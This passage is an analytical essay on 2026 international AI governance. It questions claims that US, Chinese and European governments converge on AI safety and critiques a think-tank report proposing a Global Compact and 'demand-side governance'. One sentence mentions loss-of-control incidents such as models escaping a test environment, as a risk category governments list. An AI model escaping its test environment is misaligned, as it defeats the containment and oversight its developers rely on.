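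The second half of the claim does not hold for Washington. At the India summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and led the American delegation, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The Accord signed that September was in the same spirit. The Axios reporter Zachary Basu summarized its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026): press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

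Europe and California fit the claim better, but not perfectly. The EU has begun trimming its AI Act to help companies, and California's SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement in Paris, but for different reasons. The British government complained that the text did too little on national security and lacked clarity about global governance.

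American officials have also begun to advocate sovereignty in AI, as Chinese diplomats have since 2023. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". Chinese diplomats combine sovereignty with a leading role for the UN and equal access to technology, whereas the American version involves allies buying American systems, though under both approaches the buyer's sovereignty depends on a foreign supplier.

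### "The two sides now agree on the gravest dangers"

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report from a Mumbai think tank, makes the fullest recent case for this claim. It finds that governments increasingly worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the report compares the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. It proposes a Global Compact, without a central regulator, to prevent AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control.

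The GCSP article presents these findings under the heading of risks that "nobody disputes", but later describes loss of control as the most debated of the four. The article first appeared on the Forbes website three days before GCSP co-hosted the report's launch. GCSP's name should not count as an independent endorsement of the report, because GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) disclaims responsibility for the report's accuracy.

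GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the launch notice for the report, describes the report as drawing on "expert consultations across several regions". Consultations are a good way to learn what specialists in different countries fear, but a poor way to find out whether governments agree, because the specialists' views may be closer to one another's than to those of their ministers. The report also examines laws and policies, but the GCSP article's account of them treats very different kinds of document as equivalent, as its Chinese examples show.

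| Agreement described by GCSP | Chinese evidence | What that evidence is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models begin at about 10^26 operations | A "dedicated tier" near that level in TC260's framework | Sheehan and Singer list version 2.0's grading factors as intelligence, type of use and scale, not computing power |
| Developers should test models before release | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI "require" tests of extreme risks | The laboratory's framework is voluntary, and no company has publicly adopted it |
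| Companies should report serious incidents quickly | Chinese frameworks "require" rapid reporting | TC260's emergency guidelines are practical guidance |

The first entry is the most doubtful. TC260 could in theory measure a model's "level of intelligence" by its computing power, but a reader would need to see the figure. The clearest Chinese use of 10^26 came three months after the article, in the draft export controls, where it triggers a licence, not safety tests. The American evidence has similar problems. GCSP cites the Great American AI Act, which was a discussion draft by two members of Congress. It also cites Treasury Secretary Bessent's promise in May of a protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists, but the text that Washington and Beijing published in September contained no such protocol.

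The list of four dangers may create some of the agreement. It closely matches the four in OpenAI's framework, which follow the EU's Code of Practice. If researchers sort other documents into the European categories, those documents will appear to share them.

The difference matters most for manipulation, which Chinese and Western officials would both list as a risk while trying to prevent different things. ICT4Peace's summary of the report describes the danger as influence campaigns that could undermine democratic processes and social trust. A Chinese regulator also worries about AI that manipulates public opinion, but would count a chatbot that told Chinese users about the Tiananmen killings of 1989 as an example.

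Agreement is more substantial on weapons. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain biological weapons, and TC260, the EU and the Accord's signatories all name biological or chemical threats. Both sides fear cyberattacks from criminals and from each other. Chinese and Western texts now describe much the same loss-of-control incidents, such as models escaping a test environment, but they disagree about what a developer must do next, and sometimes require nothing.

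Sundeep Waslekar, the report's principal author, told the launch meeting that countries "can agree" on a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations and on a register of dangerous incidents, according to ICT4Peace. The Compact is a reasonable proposal and would require less of governments than a treaty with inspectors, but it was ahead of where governments stood in 2026.

The report's most original idea is "demand-side governance", in which countries that do not build frontier models set safety conditions as buyers. A health ministry in Brazil or an insurer in the Emirates, for example, could refuse any AI system that lacked an independent test for hacking ability. If enough buyers did so, Chinese and American developers would have to run the tests to keep their customers, whatever their own governments required. China's diplomacy mostly offers developing countries training and technology, and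 Bletchley offered them help with capacity building, but neither treated them as customers who could refuse to buy.

This would work best for models that companies sell as a service. Strategic Foresight Group points out that open-weight releases reach users far beyond the country that regulates the developer, and buyers' rules have a similar limit. A hospital will follow its ministry's purchasing rules, but those rules don't apply to a criminal gang that downloads the weights for free.
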